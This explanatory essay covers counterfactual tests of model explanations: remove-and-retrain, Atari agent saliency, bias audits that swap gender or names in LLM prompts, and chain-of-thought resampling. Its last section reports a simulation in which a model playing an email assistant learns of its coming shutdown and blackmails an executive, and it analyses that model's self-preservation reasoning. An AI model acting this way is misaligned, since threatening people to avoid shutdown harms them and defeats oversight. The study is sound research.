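4. Measure how much less accurate it is than the original.

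A large drop in accuracy suggests that the ranking found pixels with important information. Since the new model was trained on altered images, we can't attribute the drop to unfamiliar inputs. But the test can reject a correct explanation. If x1 and x2 are always equal and the model uses only x1, a correct explanation ranks x1 first. When we remove x1 and retrain, the new model uses x2 and is as accurate as before, so x1 looks unimportant.

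*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, by Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), describes a related weakness. Suppose two images differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another. One explanation ranks the pixel with the larger difference first and another ranks it second. Either pixel is enough to tell the images apart, so accuracy falls only after we remove both, and the two explanations get the same score.

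The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. If an explanation marks the pixels that form a handwritten seven, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a seven, and the new model can learn to identify the digit from that shape. One variant, ROAD, makes the hole harder to recognise by filling it with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, but this method works only for images. Another, Eval-X, trains a single substitute model on images with randomly masked pixels, so the mask contains no information about the label during training. But as Hase and colleagues point out, a substitute may not reflect what the original model does.

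GOAR, the test Park and colleagues propose, shifts each image a little in the opposite direction to the explanation instead of deleting pixels, then adds noise and uses a diffusion model to turn the result back into a realistic image. Without this last step, the retrained model could recognise the pattern left by the shift. The test then counts how many images the retrained model gets wrong at any point as the shift increases. Park and colleagues report that its rankings agree well with those from models whose important features are known. As with the edited X-rays, the test would need a control in which the images go through the diffusion model without any shift.

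## Atari games: changing pixels and changing the state of the game

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind showed that a single neural network design could learn to play many Atari games from the screen image alone. Such a program, called an agent, learns by taking actions, receiving points and adjusting its weights to get more points. For every image, it computes a score for each possible action, such as moving left or right, and the action it takes affects the next image.

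The best-known claim about such agents concerns Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Clearing a whole column opens a tunnel, and the ball can then bounce between the ceiling and the top of the wall, clearing many bricks quickly. In *Graying the black box* (2016), Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor describe an agent that carved a tunnel on the left side of the screen and then kept the ball above the bricks for as long as possible. This behavior made it look as if agents had learned to aim at tunnels.

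### Blurring part of the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied this strategy with saliency maps. They blurred a small area of the screen, ran the network again and measured how much its output changed. If x is the image, b a blurred copy of it and M a mask that is strongest at the chosen point and fades out around it, the edited image is

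x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·b

A point's saliency is half the sum of the squared changes in the action scores when the image is edited there. One saliency map takes 256 edits, one at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 image.

An area can have high saliency without affecting what the agent does. Suppose the scores for left, stay and right are 1, 2 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.4, 1 and 0.5. The saliency is ½(0.4² + 1²) = 0.58, and the preferred action changes from stay to left. If blurring another area instead lowers all three original scores by 1, the saliency is higher, at 1.5, but the action probabilities don't change because they depend only on the differences between the scores.

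A second map shows how blurring affects the agent's estimate of the points it will earn. In Breakout, the far left of the wall suddenly became salient in this map and remained salient for 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent enters a "tunneling mode" from one frame to the next.

The game could not have produced any of the blurred images, because it draws each image with sharp edges from a stored state, which includes the positions of the ball, the paddle and the bricks. Greydanus and colleagues preferred blurring an area to covering it with a grey square because the square adds new edges and colours. But the agent never saw a blurred ball in training, so its response to one is as poorly determined as a text classifier's response to a mask token. Another method, which paints over an enemy with the background colour, can at least produce an image that the game could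 draw if the enemy were absent.

### Forty-six claims about agents

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents that relied on saliency maps. In all 46, researchers treated salient areas as the things the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims had further experimental support.

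In one of those three cases, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised its route. They added a pellet next to the route, and the agent ignored it and repeated its usual moves. Other claims were too vague for any experiment to refute, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues recommend making each claim testable by stating what is salient, what the agent has learned and what behaviour should follow. For Breakout, the claim would be that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognise a partly complete tunnel, and that the agent therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there.

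### Changing the game instead of the image

Testing such a claim requires a game that one can change. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) provides versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders that an experimenter can pause, edit and resume. The game draws an image F(s) from its state s. To make a saliency map, an experimenter tests the agent on a blurred copy of F(s). With Toybox, the experimenter can instead change the state to s′ and test the agent on F(s′), which is always an image the game can draw.

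Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Changes the image | Changes the game state | Changes the concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | yes | no | no | Blurring the ball |
| Semantics-preserving | yes | yes | no | Mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | yes | yes | yes | Moving the player somewhere else |

The term "fat-hand" comes from research on causation and describes an edit that changes more than the experimenter intended. An example would be the X-ray prompt that added fluid to the lungs and often also enlarged the heart.

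Whether an edit is semantics-preserving or fat-hand can depend on the claim being tested. Shifting only the bricks in Breakout preserves the tunnel but changes its direction from the ball. This edit is suitable for testing whether the agent recognises tunnels at all, but not for testing how it aims from a particular position.

### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues trained a Breakout agent and chose a frame in which the tunnel was highly salient. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the saliency should have moved whenever the tunnel did. To test this, they mirrored the bricks alone, mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together, and shifted the wall sideways by various distances.

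The saliency did not follow the tunnel. It weakened when the tunnel moved left and strengthened when the tunnel moved right, and moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position on the screen, and neither the tunnel itself nor its position relative to the ball and paddle could explain it.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that the claim does not hold for all possible tunnels, but the agent may still aim at tunnels in one particular place. The test still relies on saliency maps, so the result could partly reflect how the network responds to blurring. It also did not measure whether the agent sent the ball towards the tunnel.

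Tosch and colleagues had tested whether a different Breakout agent aims at tunnels. For each brick, they removed all the others in its column, so that a single hit would open a tunnel, and measured how long the agent took to clear it. An agent that aims at tunnels should be quick wherever the column is. This agent was quick in one central column, somewhat slower in the column to its left and for some bricks in the upper left, and about equally slow everywhere else. It sent the ball to predictable places whatever the layout. This is more direct evidence against a general ability to aim at tunnels, although it comes from one agent.

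### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, the player earns points by travelling along the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. The enemies move the same way in every game, so an agent that repeats its moves reaches each score at the same moment and could be using the score to keep track of time.

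The researchers edited the displayed score in four ways and followed the agent for 1,000 time steps. The last column shows how strongly changes in the points earned correlated with changes in the score's saliency, as measured by the method that paints over objects.

| Edit | Displayed score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Returns to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.27 |
| Random | Changes to a number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.14 |
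| Fixed | Stays at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.04 |
| Decreasing | Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.12 |

All four edits changed how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score hardly changed. Even a correlation of 0.27 means saliency accounts for only about 7% of the variation in points. Atrey and colleagues write that only one of the four correlations is statistically significant, but three are significant by the p-values in their appendix. Those p-values are unreliable if they were calculated as if successive moments of a game were independent.

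The experiment shows that saliency is a poor guide to the agent's behavior. But it supports part of the original explanation, because changing the score alone changed what the agent did. It is less clear whether the agent uses the score as a clock. The agent had never seen a score of 0 on a half-finished board, so its network may just respond erratically to that combination.

The third case study tested whether enemies become more salient as they approach the player. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distances in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved enemies closer or farther away. After these edits, the correlations between distance and saliency ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and none was significant. They conclude that the apparent pattern was spurious.

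The paper's appendix makes this less certain for maps based on blurring. In ordinary play, the correlation was negative for all five enemies, from −0.19 to −0.32, so closer enemies tended to be more salient. When the experimenters moved the enemies, only one correlation remained significant, at −0.13. Distance may therefore have a weak effect, but most of the pattern probably comes from something else that changes as enemies approach.

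Moving an enemy can also fail as a test of behaviour. Tosch and colleagues warn that Amidar's enemies seem to follow a fixed timetable, so an enemy that an experimenter moves will jump back to its scheduled position at the next step. To test whether an agent avoids enemies, they made each enemy's movement depend on its current position.

### Possible states and states the agent meets

An image that the game can draw may still be out-of-distribution for the agent, whose training distribution consists of the states it reached while learning. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide the states of a game into three groups:

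- on-policy states, which the agent reaches by playing as it has learned to
- off-policy states, which it doesn't reach but a different player could
- unreachable states, which make sense under the rules but which no player can reach from the start of the game

One edit in the Amidar experiments marked a single line segment as completed before the game began. No player could reach this state, because the player and the enemies were still in their starting positions. The edit brought the agent closer to finishing the level, yet the agent earned only about a tenth of its usual reward. After edits of this kind, agents often hardly moved.

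The mirrored Breakout board may be just as unfamiliar to the agent. An agent that always digs its tunnel on the left never sees a board with a tunnel only on the right. If the saliency doesn't follow the tunnel, the agent may never have learned to recognise tunnels, or it may recognise them only on familiar boards. But unfamiliar states don't always cause failure. Tosch and colleagues launched the ball at 72 different angles, and their agent handled most of them, including some it had probably never met in training.

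To check whether the edited states were simply harder, Witty and colleagues trained new agents on the edited games and compared their rewards with what the original agent earned in the normal game. New agents earned 77% of that reward on boards with completed segments and 90% from random starting positions, so these states are playable and the original agent generalised poorly. With some enemies removed, the new agent earned only 14%, so we could conclude little about generalisation from a low reward for the original agent there.

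This control doesn't show whether the original agent recognises tunnels. To test that, one could compare boards from the agent's own games in which tunnels appear in different places while the ball and paddle are in similar positions. If the agent aims at all of these tunnels but not at the mirrored one, it recognises tunnels but generalises poorly. If its tunnels are always in the same place, one can't tell from its normal play whether it responds to the tunnel or the location, just as one can't tell from real applicants' data which of two loan features a model uses if the two are always equal.

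A useful control would be to remove the same number of bricks without creating a tunnel, so that the board is about as unfamiliar as the mirrored one. If the agent plays normally on this board but ignores the mirrored tunnel, it probably does not aim at tunnels. If it plays badly on both, the experiment provides little evidence about whether it does.

Predicting a specific mistake also helps. If the Amidar agent uses the score as a clock, showing it the score from 100 steps earlier should make it attempt the moves it made then. We wouldn't expect that particular mistake from a network that merely responds badly to unfamiliar images.

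Probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal state, might also show whether a Breakout network still represents the tunnel after the board has changed. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how probes can identify an agent's planned moves.

A counterfactual search can also produce an image that looks realistic but shows a state the agent could never reach. Olson, Neal and colleagues trained a generative model to change a Space Invaders image so that the agent would choose a different action. In their *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019), people rated the realism of these images at 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.0 for real ones. *RACCER* (2023) gives priority to states that the agent can reach by following its own policy, because two similar-looking states can be many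 actions apart.

### Editing the memory of the original games

More recent work edits the original games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, present HackAtari, which overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs. It includes more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

One HackAtari variation tests a shortcut in Pong. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the paddle's height. Earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues found that agents do this, even though their saliency maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that watches the ball. In this variation, the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. This should make the game no harder for a person, but hiding the opponent or changing its behaviour makes agents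 play worse.

Blüml and colleagues argue that an agent's failure at a harder game may only show poor adaptation, so they focused on variations that make games easier. To check that the variations were easier, they asked people to play 15 games and one variation of each. People's scores rose on 13 of the variations. The agents' scores mostly fell, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn directly from pixels, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15.

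The comparison with people is useful, but it somewhat exaggerates the contrast between people and agents. Blüml and colleagues chose variations on which most agents had already done badly, and the participants always played the variation last, when they had more practice.

Some of the failures may have causes other than a shortcut. In one variation of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, all the cars stand still. An agent trained only with moving cars may fail because the scene is unfamiliar, without relying on any wrong cue. The Pong edit is better evidence of a shortcut because it breaks one suspected link, between the position of the opponent's paddle and the position of the ball. A stronger test would shift the opponent's paddle by a fixed amount while the ball approaches. An agent that uses the paddle to locate the ball should then miss by a corresponding amount.

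All these methods would be easier to judge if we knew how the system under study worked. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, rebuilt the Atari console as a program that reproduces the original's memory and screen exactly on 64 games and lets researchers calculate gradients. In Space Invaders, the ordinary gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero, even though the joystick moves the player's cannon, because the console uses a whole number for the cannon's position. A smoothed calculation correctly highlights the cannon's edges. So far, Maier and colleagues have tested explanations only of the console, whose workings they know, not of an agent that has learned to play on it.

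## Patient gender and applicants' names: changing one detail in a prompt

One way to test a language model for bias is to send it two prompts that differ only in a person's name or gender and compare the answers. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Matton and colleagues, who asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man and candidate B a 26-year-old woman, each with a short list of strengths. Over 100 trials, the model chose A 26% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose A, now a woman, 70% of the time.

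The method comes from correspondence audits, in which researchers send employers matched applications under different names. The best known is Bertrand and Mullainathan's "Are Emily and Greg more employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" (2004). According to *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), callback rates in such audits differed by 50% between the groups.

An employer would notice two identical applications, so auditors have to compare averages over many employers. A researcher can give a language model both versions of the same application as many times as they like, but the model may change its answer even when nothing relevant has changed.

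### Rewording a sentence instead of changing the gender

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 919 questions from MedQA, leaving out those where gender was clinically relevant. MedQA is a collection of medical exam questions that each describe a patient and offer four answers. They then changed the patient's gender throughout, for example from "he" to "she". As a control edit, they reworded one randomly chosen sentence without changing its meaning. The table shows how many answers changed in two versions of the language model DeepSeek-R1.

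| Model | Gender changed | Sentence reworded | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Changing the patient's gender changed the smaller model's diagnosis in about 137 of the 919 cases, while rewording a sentence, the control, changed about 130. Yang and colleagues conclude that the result gives no reason to think the smaller model is especially sensitive to gender.

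The larger model changed its answers more often when the patient's gender was changed than when the prompt was reworded, a statistically significant difference of 1.4 percentage points. The smaller model's difference was 0.8 points and was not significant. The smaller model changed its answers about twice as often as the larger one regardless of the edit, which makes a small effect of gender harder to detect.

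Equal flip rates (the percentages of answers that change) don't rule out bias either. Suppose rewording a set of prompts changes 20 diagnoses, ten from heart disease to anxiety and ten from anxiety to heart disease. If changing the patients in those prompts from men to women also changes 20 diagnoses, but all from heart disease to anxiety, the flip rates are the same even though the model treats women differently. The bias shows up only in the direction of the changes.

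### What else changes with the gender

A prompt can mention a patient's gender in many ways, such as "she", "a 28-year-old woman" or "gender: female". If the model responds differently to these wordings, changing the gender has no single effect. A doctor studying the effect of weight loss has the same problem, since patients can diet, exercise or have surgery, and each has its own effects on health.

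Researchers who study causation call such an intervention a compound treatment. Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a prompt is one, because it bundles the intended change with a change in wording. They describe three ways to deal with this:

- specify the intervention so precisely that its different versions have the same effect
- make the change in several different wordings and check that the effect stays the same
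- estimate an average effect over the versions

They follow the third approach and compare the average effect of a gender edit with that of harmless rewording. The result still applies only to the wordings they used, not to gender in the abstract. The result would be stronger if they also used the second approach, for example by stating the gender once in a pronoun and once on a separate line.

The control edit should also change about as much text as the gender edit. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Yang and colleagues calculate the share of tokens that the gender edit changes and prompt another language model, GPT-5.2, for a paraphrase that changes the same share. They allow up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of that target. If none succeeds, they use the closest attempt that does not exceed it.

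One prompt comes from a 28-year-old woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes. Changing her gender affects one of the 58 tokens, the "F" in "28F". The matched paraphrase also changes one token, turning a "somewhat intense ache" into a "fairly intense ache".

Matching matters because paraphrases that change more of the text have larger effects. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. The paraphrases serve the same purpose as the random patches in the chest X-ray experiment.

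### Changes that a flip rate misses

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 for the original prompt and 0.85 after the edit. The answer is "yes" both times, so the change doesn't affect the flip rate. If the probability instead falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the answer flips, even though the drop is the same size.

Yang and colleagues therefore also compare the probabilities themselves. One of their measures is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If P and Q are the model's distributions over the answers before and after the edit, and M is their average, then

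JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)]

where each sum runs over the possible answers k. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 has a JSD of 0.021, and the fall from 0.55 to 0.45 has one of 0.007. By this measure, the change that the flip rate misses is three times as large as the one it counts.

For each prompt, they then subtract the JSD of the paraphrase from the JSD of the gender edit and test whether the average difference is above zero. This paired test can find a small effect even if some prompts are much more sensitive than others. For example, if the gender edit has a JSD of 0.02 on one prompt and 0.30 on another, and the paraphrase has 0.01 and 0.29, the difference is 0.01 on both prompts.

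In simulations with a known effect, JSD detected moderate effects far more reliably than the flip rate did. But JSD requires the probabilities of the possible answers, which some companies don't release for their models.

### Earlier findings with the new control

Yang and colleagues used this method to re-examine MedPerturb, a set of edited patient descriptions. Gourabathina and colleagues published the set in 2025 and reported that changes in gender and writing style affected language models more than human experts. Each description comes with three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they should visit a clinic, and whether they need resources such as lab tests. The edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add uncertain language such as "I think", or add colourful language such as exclamations.

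The study ran 120 tests, using 100 descriptions, two versions of the language model Llama 3.1 and five measures of change. Only 5 tests were significant after a correction for multiple testing, and all 5 involved the colourful-language edit with the smaller model. This edit changed answers to the question about managing at home more often than the paraphrase did, by 17 percentage points. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

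Two further checks suggest that the method can distinguish real effects from noise. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. Making the patient a year older had almost no effect on the answers to the same question.

However, a test that detects an effect this large can still miss a small one. The sample had only one hundred descriptions, and the correction required a p-value below about 0.004. Rewording can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the control too strict. Any effect of gender was therefore too small to distinguish from rewording in this sample, but there may still have been one.

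The direction of the changes matters even more in their reanalysis of DiscrimEval, Tamkin and colleagues' 2023 set of 70 decisions about people. The larger Llama model was more likely to output "yes" for a black person than for an otherwise identical white person. The average difference was 1.00 in log odds, which multiplies the odds of a yes by 2.7. None of the 14 comparisons by race, gender or age showed a significant difference relative to paraphrases.

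These tests compare only the size of the changes. If rewording raised the odds in half of the decisions and lowered them in the other half, its average effect would be close to zero, whereas the average effect of race is large and positive. One would need the average change from the paraphrases, including its sign, to find out whether the preference for black people is an effect of rewording. Yang and colleagues ran directional tests on a different dataset, about pain treatment. Only 1 of the 12 showed a significant disadvantage for black or Asian patients, and that test did not use paraphrases.

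### Professors and nurses

A test with a direction found clear gender bias in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. For their main results, Yang and colleagues used 4,472 biographies, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, and asked two versions of the language model Qwen3 to name each person's profession. They then swapped the gender and estimated β in

y_swapped − y_paraphrased = β · d + error

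Here y is the log odds of "professor", and d is +1 if the swap makes the person female and −1 if it makes the person male. If editing the prompt tended to raise the log odds whichever way the gender was swapped, that effect would cancel out in the estimate.

The result was about −0.5 in log odds for both models and was highly statistically significant. If a model gave a man's biography a 50% chance of describing a professor rather than a nurse, changing the man to a woman would lower that chance to 38%. But the log odds typically lie 15 to 20 points from their average, so a shift of half a point rarely changes the answer. For the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did.

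This is strong evidence that the models associate gender with these occupations. Whether the association is harmful depends on how someone uses the model. The association hardly changes the answers here, but it could affect people whose cases are close to the threshold.

### Simple and realistic hiring prompts

Hiring decisions can include many such borderline cases. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether findings from simple hiring prompts also apply to more realistic ones. They gave language models real CVs from people in information technology and changed only the name and pronouns to suggest a black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and they averaged the results over all four.

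The simple prompts contained little besides the CV and the instructions. The realistic ones added the name of a company, such as Meta or General Motors, and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some also included a location or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The table shows the difference between black and white applicants' interview rates for three commercial models: GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

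| Prompt | Form of the answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Yes or no | Close to zero |
| With details about Meta | Yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| With details about Meta | Short reasoning, then yes or no | Not measurable |
| With details about Meta, top 10% only | Short reasoning, then yes or no | Bias returns |

(In the last row, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone.)

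Results also changed for four models with public weights: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3. With simple prompts, their interview rates differed between demographic groups by at most about 2 percentage points. With the details about Meta, the difference for Mistral rose to 11 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured black over white applicants and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description had little effect.

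Karvonen and Marks did not compare the name changes with paraphrases, but general sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain a bias that always goes in the same direction. If names changed the decisions at random, about as many CVs would get an interview only under the white name as only under the black name.

Names can suggest social class or age as well as race, so the direction of the difference in interview rates doesn't by itself show what the models responded to. An edit inside the open models gives some evidence that it was race. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of invented scenarios to find the direction in which a network's activations differ between black and white people. They then moved the activations to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 points.

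The edit also worked when the CVs had no names but mentioned an alumni group, either from a historically black college such as Howard or Morehouse, or from Georgetown or Emory. College names also indicate a college's prestige and region, but an edit based on race would be less likely to remove a preference that came from prestige or region.

The realistic details may have revealed an existing preference rather than created one. The share of applicants accepted by the open models fell as follows:

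| Model | Simple prompts | Realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 54% |

If a model accepts nearly everyone, few applicants are close to the threshold, so a small preference changes few decisions. The fall from 0.95 to 0.85 has the same problem. With a stricter threshold, more applicants would be close to it, which could also explain why the bias returned with the top 10% instruction. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" in the simple prompts would show whether the preference was already there.

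An employer can learn little from a test on simple prompts about a system that will receive longer ones. The simple prompts may all be realistic as text and still fall outside the distribution of inputs the system receives in use. The employer should run the test with its own instructions, company details and acceptance rate. Even the realistic prompts in this study usually lacked a detailed job description.

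### Repeating the prompt without an edit

Sending the same prompt several times is a simpler control than paraphrasing. Many language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) used this control with 572 CVs for jobs in 11 occupations. They tested two generative models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, and two decision models, JEV and Laya, which return probabilities for fixed options without writing any text. They scored the unedited CVs seven times and recorded how often candidates dropped out of the top five for their job. Then they added one line to each CV, either a name or a statement such as "Gender: Female".

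| Model | Dropped out in repeated runs | Dropped out after an edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| JEV | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |

Neither generative model showed a significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on scores or ranks. Someone who ran Luna once before and once after an edit could easily mistake its ordinary variation between runs for discrimination. JEV did show significant effects, but they were small, at most 0.37 points on a 100-point scale. They were detectable partly because JEV varies so little between runs.

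The first two columns are not fully comparable. The repeated runs rescored every candidate, but after an edit Ul Haq and colleagues rescored only the edited CV and kept the other scores fixed. Fixing those scores removes much of the random variation and probably explains why candidates dropped out less often after an edit to Sol's input than in its repeated runs. A fairer control would rescore one unedited CV at a time.

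Laya shows why variation between repeated runs is not a sufficient baseline for judging the effect of an edit. It always gives the same answer to the same CV, so any change after an edit exceeds that baseline. But adding a line lowered the ranks of nearly all groups, including the reference groups. Adding "Gender: Male" made 17.6% of the top candidates drop out, and adding "Gender: Female" made 15.7% drop out. Laya seems to respond mostly to the presence of an extra line, whatever it says.

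The two controls also gave different results for MedPerturb. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers more than repeated runs did, but its effect was also significant compared with paraphrases in only 2 of those 14. Differences between the two statistical tests may explain part of the gap.

### Instability without a consistent direction

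In some hiring systems, one language model summarises a CV and another scores the summary. Nghiem and colleagues generated nearly a million summaries of synthetic CVs under names associated with eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and one judging how well the applicant suited the job. Two language models then scored the applicants from 1 to 10.

When the models scored the CVs directly, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When the models were given only the evaluative sentence, scores did not differ meaningfully between groups, but the scores for the same CV varied more from name to name. An audit that compared only group averages would miss this variation. The share of CVs whose highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points rose from 5.4% to 14.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and from 8.1% to 20.6% with Gemma.

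It is less clear how much of the instability comes from the names. The highest and lowest of eight scores can differ even if names have no effect, so isolating that effect also requires the range of scores for eight summaries written under the same name. Nghiem and colleagues did compare name changes with repeated runs under one name for the wording of the summaries. Of the CVs with unusually large changes after a name swap, 72 to 88% also had them when the name stayed the same, so name changes mostly affected cases that were already unstable.

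Nghiem and colleagues also found that swapping names across racial groups caused large changes more often than swapping names within a group, and they attribute this to the demographic contrast. But the names within a group shared a surname and differed only in the first name, while names from different groups differed in both, and a larger edit tends to have a larger effect. Swapping names within a group that differ in both first name and surname would test whether the demographic contrast explains the result.

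### When the new detail contradicts the rest

Changing one word can make a prompt contradictory. If someone changes "man" to "woman" in a description of a patient with prostate cancer, the model might respond as if the word were a typing error or the patient were transgender. Its answer would then depend on how it interprets the contradiction, and would be weak evidence of how it treats most women. MedPerturb leaves out conditions such as prostate and ovarian cancer for this reason. Its results therefore don't cover the cases where confusion about gender could do the most harm.

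Other mismatches are easier to overlook. The woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes is 5 feet 3 inches tall, close to average height for an American woman. If we change only the gender, the patient becomes an unusually short man. Such men exist, so the edited prompt is still possible, but it is less likely than the original.

We could also raise the height to 5 feet 9 inches, which is typical for a man. But at the same weight, this lowers the body mass index from 35 to just under 30, and the patient is no longer obese. If the model gives different advice, the reason could be the gender, the height or the lower body mass index. Raising the weight too would keep the index constant but add another change.

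The better edit depends on the question, as does the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values. Changing only the gender shows whether the model uses the stated gender. Changing the related details as well shows whether it treats a typical man differently from a typical woman. A model could ignore the stated gender but give worse advice to shorter people, and only the second test would reveal the resulting disadvantage for women.

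Details in a CV are connected in similar ways. Morehouse is a men's college, so a woman's name on a graduate's CV is a contradiction. Removing a detail can also cause problems. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that details often depend on each other, so taking one out changes what the remaining text means. If an auditor deletes a mention of maternity leave to make a CV suitable for a man, the CV has an unexplained gap that the model may respond to.

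When the mismatch is mild, one can separate the effect of gender from that of an unusual height with four prompts that pair each gender with heights of 5 feet 3 inches and 5 feet 9 inches. If changing the gender has the same effect at both heights, the unusual height probably isn't responsible for it. This doesn't work for prostate cancer, because no realistic prompt describes a typical woman with the disease.

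## A language model's written reasoning: inserted and resampled sentences

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They generate it one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and everything written so far. The model's own sentences therefore become part of its input, and an experimenter can stop the model partway, change a sentence and let it continue.

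Since the model chooses tokens partly at random, a single chain of thought, or trace, is only one of many it could have written. *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper by Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, therefore measures a sentence's importance by resampling. The model continues many times from the same point, and the experimenter compares the answers.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to compare two kinds of edit. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new sentence after the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise. To make an on-policy edit, researchers have the model write the next sentence many times and keep the versions with the desired meaning. Handwritten sentences count as off-policy, as do sentences the same model wrote in a different trace. On-policy sentences are within the distribution of text that the model itself writes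 in use.

### The blackmail traces

The main test case is a simulation that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. A language model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. The emails reveal that Kyle, the new chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 pm, and that he is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair.

Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Another language model sorted the endings into six groups: explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, a professional appeal, or acceptance. The importance of a sentence S is

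importance(S) = D_KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

Here A is the ending when S stays in place, and A′ is the ending when the model writes another sentence T instead. The condition T ≉ S means that only replacements with a different meaning count. (A small network turns sentences into lists of numbers, and two sentences count as different if the similarity of their lists is below the median.) D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions:

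D_KL[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(k) log[P(k)/Q(k)]

Suppose 90% of the continuations with the sentence end in blackmail, and 70% of those without it do. If we count two outcomes, blackmail and everything else, the divergence is 0.7 · log(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.1) = 0.15. If the share without the sentence is 88% instead of 70%, the divergence is 0.002.

This measure can miss an important sentence because the model may write the same thing again a little later. If someone removes the plan to threaten Kyle, it may return three sentences further on. Macar and colleagues therefore also measure resilience:

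1. Resample from the position of the sentence.
2. Find the new sentence that is closest to it in meaning.
3. If the two are similar enough, add one to the score and resample again from the new sentence.
4. Stop when no similar sentence appears.

They then calculate a stricter version of importance, using only continuations in which the content never returns.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their strict importance was also negligible, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan had more influence. Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about self-preservation are closer to rationalisations than to causes of the blackmail.

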